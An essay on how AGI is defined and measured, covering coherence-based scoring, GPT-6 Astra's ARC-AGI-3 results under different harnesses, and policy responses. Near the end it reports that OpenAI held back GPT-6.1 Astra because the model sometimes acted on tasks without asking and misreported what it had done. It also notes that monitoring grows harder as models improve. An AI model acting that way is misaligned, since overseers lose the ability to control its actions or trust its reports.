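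A single ridiculous mistake or brilliant test result seems to be weak evidence about a system's general ability. A pattern of mistakes matters more, because a system that often invents facts is unreliable for many purposes, whatever the cause.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop an idea of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls machines with such mixed abilities "savant systems". She warned that people who expect a machine to resemble a normal person before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard. Similarly, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes advanced AI as an "alien mind" that cannot be compared directly with human intelligence on a single scale.

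The argument is a strong objection to a precise overall number but a weaker objection to ranking systems at all. If one system is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, it ranks higher whatever the weights. GPT-5 scored at least as many points as GPT-4 on all ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, so we can call it more capable, at least on those tests, without deciding how much memory should count relative to mathematics. The choice of weights becomes a problem when each of the two is better at something, as when we compare GPT-5 with a person. Even then, a particular purpose may suggest suitable weights, since a hospital choosing a system to read X-rays has good reason to ignore how well it writes poetry.

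*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes keeping an overall number by treating each mind as a point in a space with many dimensions. The point's distance from zero measures overall competence, and the distance between a machine's point and a person's measures how alien the machine is. Separating competence from likeness to people is useful because Harnad's scale cannot represent a machine that is extremely able and very unlike us.

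But the overall number still depends on the units. Suppose machine A scores 3 for memory and 4 for reasoning, while machine B scores 4 and 2. Their distances from zero are 5 and about 4.5, so A is ahead. If the testers mark memory out of 20 instead of 10, the memory scores double, the distances become about 7.2 and 8.2, and B is ahead.

### Averaging an uneven profile

How we combine scores matters as much as how we weight them. Suppose a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 1 on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 90.1, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product, is only about 63. The geometric mean is lower because it lets strong scores make up for much less of a weak one.

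Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied this point to the scores in *A Definition of AGI*, which adds up the marks for ten abilities. He thought that a system should not seem general if it completely lacks an essential ability. He used a family of averages that includes both of the ones above:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for each ability, $n$ is the number of abilities and $p$ controls how far strong scores can compensate for weak ones. With $p = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0. At $p = -1$ it gives the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull almost to zero. Fourati averaged the results over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 and called this average a measure of coherence.

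| Kind of average | Nine scores of 100 and one of 1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic ($p = 1$) | 90 | 27 | 58 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 83 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric ($p = 0$) | 63 | 0 | 16 |
| $p = -0.5$ | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic ($p = -1$) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Coherence-based score** | 56 | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5's total therefore falls from 58 to 24, mainly because it scores zero for storing new memories. (Fourati started from 58, although the ten published scores add up to 57.) Fourati also calculated that raising the memory storage score to 30, with nothing else changed, would increase the ordinary average by only 3 points but the geometric mean from 16 to about 55. A developer who wanted a higher coherence-based score would have a strong reason to work on memory first.

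The size of the fall depends partly on how Fourati handled zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero however good the other scores were, so he replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. The published result of 16 is consistent with a replacement of 0.0001 points out of 100. With a replacement of one point, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39 and its coherence-based score about 36. The tests can't distinguish almost no ability from none, so the data give no reason to prefer the smaller replacement.

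The result also depends on how finely we divide the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but it got no marks for one of the five parts, the card game with changing rules. The geometric mean of the five parts is 5%, or 19% if the larger parts count for more. Fourati concluded from this that even 24 was too generous. But if we divided abilities finely enough, most people would also score very low on almost any of them, because nearly everyone has some small thing they cannot do at all.

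Fourati offered some outside support for his measure. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles, and these results are closer to Fourati's score of 24 for the model than to 58. His score of 7 for GPT-4 is close to the 6% it scored on a set of hard reasoning questions. This is weak evidence, because the percentages depend on how hard the designers made the puzzles.

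How much a strength should make up for a weakness depends on the work. A translator who forgets each document after finishing it can do excellent work, but a nurse who forgets her patients overnight cannot. Fourati acknowledged that no single number captures general intelligence and recommended publishing the ordinary average alongside the stricter measures.

### Whether AGI should guide research

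The philosophers' objection concerns measurement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue more broadly that AGI is a bad goal for AI research even if somebody manages to define it. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and they think talk of AGI makes these traps worse.

Two laboratories can both say they are working towards AGI while one means a machine that earns money and the other a machine that learns as a child does. They will seem to agree about the goal, so nobody asks whether either version is worth pursuing. Vague goals also produce bad science, because a researcher who has not said in advance what would count as failure can interpret almost any result as progress. Companies and research communities may adopt a goal because of money, fashion or luck, and the people the technology will affect often have no part in choosing the goal.

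They call another trap "generality debt", by analogy with the extra work that programmers create for later when they take shortcuts. A developer who promises a general system can put off deciding what it is for and how to test it, whereas a company building a system to detect one kind of tumour has to decide both at the start.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field pursue many specific goals at once and involve a wider range of people in choosing them. If the field insists on one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is a weak point in their case, because people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI. Their evidence that the traps exist is also stronger than their evidence that talk of AGI worsens them. As they acknowledge, researchers were chasing scores on flawed tests long before AGI became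 a common goal.

They considered the reply that better definitions would solve the problem, using the grid by Morris and colleagues as an example. They conceded that the grid probably reduces the illusion of consensus, because Morris and colleagues set out the disagreements openly. They also thought a public standard could make the values behind it clearer by stating which risks each level is meant to address. They still rejected the reply, mainly because people will attach exaggerated hopes and fears to words as attractive as "intelligence" and "general", however carefully researchers define them.

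There is a good case for graded definitions as descriptions, because people who disagree about AGI can use the same grid. Those who think the chatbots of 2023 were AGIs and those who require far more can each point to the level they mean. The grid allows some vagueness, but a shared vocabulary needs less precision than a contract or a law. Rating a system separately on each kind of task can also reveal a danger that a single verdict would hide. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes skilled at chemical engineering before it is good at ethical reasoning.

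"Levels of AGI" uses the levels of driving automation as a model, but they fit only part of its proposal. The driving levels depend on how much of the driving the car does and when a person has to take over, whereas the paper's grid ranks systems by how well they perform. The driving levels are therefore a better precedent for the paper's separate scale of autonomy.

People can use a grid without wanting to reach its top level, just as a doctor can measure blood pressure without wanting it to rise. But companies that build AI have reasons to treat the next level as a target. AGI remained OpenAI's goal, for example, after the company introduced its five levels.

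## GPT-6 Astra measured on the early and the later scales

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within days executives at OpenAI and Nvidia had linked it to the arrival of AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time". He added that "it might be about this model", as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. According to a column in Infobae, an Argentine news site, he ended the press conference by welcoming his audience to the AGI era. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, then said that "AGI has arrived."

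The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. The society, an association of researchers that runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published the paper on 10 September. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's game and Nilsson's employment test to the Levels of AGI.

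OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on multi-step business tasks. The AGI Society could cite only earlier GPT models' results for Turing's game, and it noted that nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed abilities.

OpenAI had also announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped formalize and check it. The AGI Society warned that abilities spread across several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them, a distinction that Nilsson's test does not make.

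### Why ARC-AGI-3 gave two scores

The best independent evidence about Astra comes from ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan how to reach the goal.

ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. People can solve all of the games. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A system therefore has to win in few actions.

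ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what information the model retains between requests. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's memory features, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the older parts of long games, a process called compaction.

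| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did almost as well without extra reasoning as with a lot of it, but its score varied from 17.5% to 62.7% under the Standard harness. This suggests that the main difficulty under the Standard harness was writing down everything it would need later, though the low score at "low" effort is odd and may be partly due to chance.

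The harness matters for other models too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the two settings, retained reasoning and compaction, on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 7.8% under the Standard harness, and tripling that would give only about 23%, so Astra's result can't be due to the settings alone. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built. Opus 5 had scored 30.2% under the Standard harness.

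Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still about an eightfold improvement. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that those two models, from earlier in 2026, scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

Which score better represents Astra depends on whether we rank the model or the whole system. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, which also treats every company's models alike. But the adapter seems closer to the conditions under which people played, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago without writing it down. A person who forgot everything except her notes after each turn would probably do badly too.

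With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The organization had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a compact shorthand. One line recorded the turn number, the player's position, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added programs to deal with guards and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize warned against comparing that setup with the human tests, because the human players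 had no such tools.

Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, said on OpenAI's launch page that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize wrote that it was not claiming Astra is AGI. The two statements are consistent because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they cover only a small part of that. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result.

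OpenAI's own figures need more caution. A draft sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, while the published page gave 99.9%. These match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort, so OpenAI seems to have replaced one run with a better one. According to The Next Web, Astra's reported rate of invented answers also changed on the published page, from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, call it "benchmaxxing" when developers rerun tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI had a more innocent explanation for the changes, that test settings often change in the last hours before a launch.

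### What researchers made of the claim

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived earlier than Brockman and Huang claim. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language", a view he and Norvig published in 2023. He argues that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that can do it well can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

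Language and reasoning can be separated in people, since some who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such separation. If he is right, Astra is AGI, but its launch marks no threshold because the chatbots of 2023 were AGI too.

Joscha Bach, also an early AGI researcher, disagrees about the "G". He thinks a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. His criterion is efficiency, like Chollet's, but it counts everything a system read before the test. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes during the games, so Astra can beat people there and still fall far short of Bach's criterion.

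Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. He finds that it lacks a creative spark. If speed is its only advantage, as his description suggests, Astra would be weakly superhuman, in Vinge's terms, at the work Goertzel gives it.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age (2026), a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that ARC-AGI-3 measures only fluid intelligence and the ability to adapt efficiently. He suspects that the word "general" means there will never be a single test for AGI. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, was more open to changing his mind and wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

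These researchers mostly agree about what Astra can do but disagree about whether AGI requires breadth, efficient learning, creativity or all of these. Further scores on ARC-AGI-3 could not settle that disagreement.

### Astra on seven scales

The verdicts in this table are inferences from applying each scale's criterion to the published evidence, not judgments by the people who devised the scales.

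| Scale | Verdict on Astra | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad's levels | t1, the "toy" level | Very sure that nobody has shown more |
| Moravec's generations | Human level in computing power, but no place as a robot | Fairly sure |
| Hall's kinds | Diahuman | Very sure, because the category is so broad |
| Yudkowsky's three stages | Below stage I, or at stage I if its tools count as part of it | Moderately sure |
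| OpenAI's Charter | Not AGI | Fairly sure |
| Levels of AGI | General, at Emerging or Competent | Unsure which |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Probably between 57 and 90 points out of 100 | Fairly sure that it is below 100, unsure of the number |

**Harnad.** Earlier GPT models could already pass for people in short typed conversations, but T2 requires exchanging letters with many people over a lifetime. Nobody could have run that test on a model released in September. A lifelong pen-pal would also have to remember letters from decades earlier, and compaction, which discards detail, looks like a poor substitute for that kind of memory. Astra therefore stays at t1, with GPT-4.5 and Deep Blue.

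A single H100 chip working with low-precision numbers already exceeds Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power, and a model like Astra almost certainly runs on several. The comparison is rough, because the chips serve many users at once and each conversation gets only a share. Astra also reasons about a model of how a game works, which resembles the method of Moravec's fourth generation of robots. But Astra has no body, so it can't do the simple chores that define the first generation.

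Astra's mix of abilities is what Hall meant by the diahuman phase. It is far beyond most people at mathematics and uses fewer moves than the typical player in unfamiliar games, but it completed fewer than half of the business tasks on the AGI Society's list.

It is harder to judge how far through the phase Astra has got. Hall expected machines near the end of it to decide what they need to learn. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra had to work out what was worth learning about each game, but it did not choose the games. Nothing in these results suggests that it is near the epihuman level, which is that of about a thousand very bright people.

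**Yudkowsky.** A seed AI at stage I of Yudkowsky's scale already modifies itself. Astra doesn't change its own parameters when it plays a game, and OpenAI's automated research helps people build later models. But Astra did write programs that extended what it could do in the maze game. If we rank the model together with its tools, as Burnell and colleagues would, it improved a part of the system that it understood to some extent, which would place it at stage I or a little beyond.

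**OpenAI's Charter.** Whether a model meets the Charter's definition of AGI depends on both its performance at paid work and its autonomy. Part of the evidence on performance comes from GDPval, a test OpenAI published in 2025. Judges compare a model's work with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations without knowing which is which. According to Infobae, judges rated the work of GPT-5.2 Thinking as good as or better than the professional's in 70.9% of cases in December 2025. This figure includes ties, so a model could score 100% without outperforming any professional. The tasks also came with complete instructions, which employers often don't give.

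Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval. In September 2026 it replaced the human professional with an AI model as the fixed point of its scale. This makes sense for comparing models with each other, but it removes the comparison with people that the Charter requires. Astra ranked lower on this version than Sol had.

METR's measurements of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, show how much measured autonomy depends on the required reliability. At a 50% success rate, the model could complete tasks that would take an expert about 12 hours, but at 80% the figure fell to about 70 minutes.

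OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, on 28 September. Saachi Jain, who is responsible for the company's safety systems, said the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking and did not always report accurately what it had done. This makes it highly autonomous in one sense, but few employers would want it to work unsupervised. Since much paid work is also physical, Astra falls short of the Charter's definition of AGI on most readings. A reader who counts only work done on a computer and accepts some supervision could argue that it is close.

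On the Levels of AGI scale, Astra clearly belongs in the "General" column. To be Competent, it must match the median skilled adult at enough tasks. The GDPval result for an older model suggests that Astra can do this for many well-specified kinds of office work. The human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 can't be used for this comparison, because the players were members of the public with no special skill.

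Astra is weaker on the metacognitive abilities that Morris and colleagues also require. Artificial Analysis found that Astra's rate of invented answers on a knowledge test was 51%, down from 92% for Sol. Despite this improvement, Astra still seems bad at recognizing what it doesn't know. On their scale, Astra is probably Competent if passing a majority of tasks is enough, and Emerging if it must pass nearly all of them.

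**The ten abilities.** Hendrycks and colleagues have not published a score for Astra. If it is at least as good as GPT-5 at every ability, it would score at least GPT-5's 57 points. If, like GPT-5, it can't store new memories, it can score at most 90. OpenAI's memory features would probably not earn those ten points, since saving a file is different from learning from experience, as the column in Infobae points out. Astra may well have gained the three points that GPT-5 missed for on-the-spot reasoning, since working out the rules of an unfamiliar game is a similar skill.

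Artificial Analysis also combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. At launch Astra scored 61 on it, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Within a week, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder tasks, which moved Astra into a tie with Fable 5.1 for first place in the table of 7 September.

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

The United States government has gone further than Brockman and Huang, at least in its choice of words. President Donald Trump's order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's stated reason, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate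 or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes Trump as saying "It's not artificial" and "It's very powerful."

The order renames artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" but, for now, keeps the existing definition in federal law, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. A program that suggests films would qualify. Unlike Bostrom's definition, this one has no threshold and no comparison with the best human brains.

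*What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order changes no statute, places no duties on private companies and carries no penalties. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition to the president and to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence. Only Congress could then put it into law. A broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under laws that rely on the present one.

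The order does not specify whether the White House must publish the proposal, and no text seems to have been published by the end of November. On the day the proposal was due, Trump complained that a television presenter kept saying "artificial". According to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, he wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* notes that he did not explain who would have to use the term or how anyone would enforce it.

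On 30 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged* reproduces the order, which describes the new name as a distraction from a failure to deal with safety risks. The same program can now be called super intelligence in a federal office and artificial intelligence in a California state office, without anyone having tested it in either.

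### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that the industry limit how far AI may surpass people, with limits that could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. A News reports that they wrote that even a system designed to do what people intend could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, and that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Federal agencies had by then been under orders for two months to use the word "superintelligence" for technology that OpenAI was already selling.

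Unlike the executive order, the proposal includes something to measure. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base thresholds on perplexity, used alongside other tests, and calls it the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

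Here $N$ is the number of words in the text and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If a text has two words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

OpenAI wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. Passing the first threshold would depend mainly on whether developers can reliably monitor their models, which has become harder as models have become more capable. OpenAI has also decided to publish its own progress on perplexity. It has an interest in common rules, since it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and complained of the "real competitive cost". That interest does not make the proposal wrong, and a company is more likely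 to pause if it can do so without losing ground to its rivals.

Perplexity would let developers compare models fairly well if they all used the same private text and divided it into words the same way. It is much less suitable for measuring how far models are from people. Researchers can ask people to guess the next word, but large models probably already do this better than most people, while still failing at things that most people find easy. Pachocki, whose essay of 22 November called for shared measures of progress and prepared the ground for the proposal, has doubted that any single scale can compare advanced AI with people.

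The results on ARC-AGI-3 show another weakness of a limit on perplexity alone. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, the software around the model, and Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the harness kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next. Perplexity measures only how well the model predicts text, so it was the same with both harnesses.
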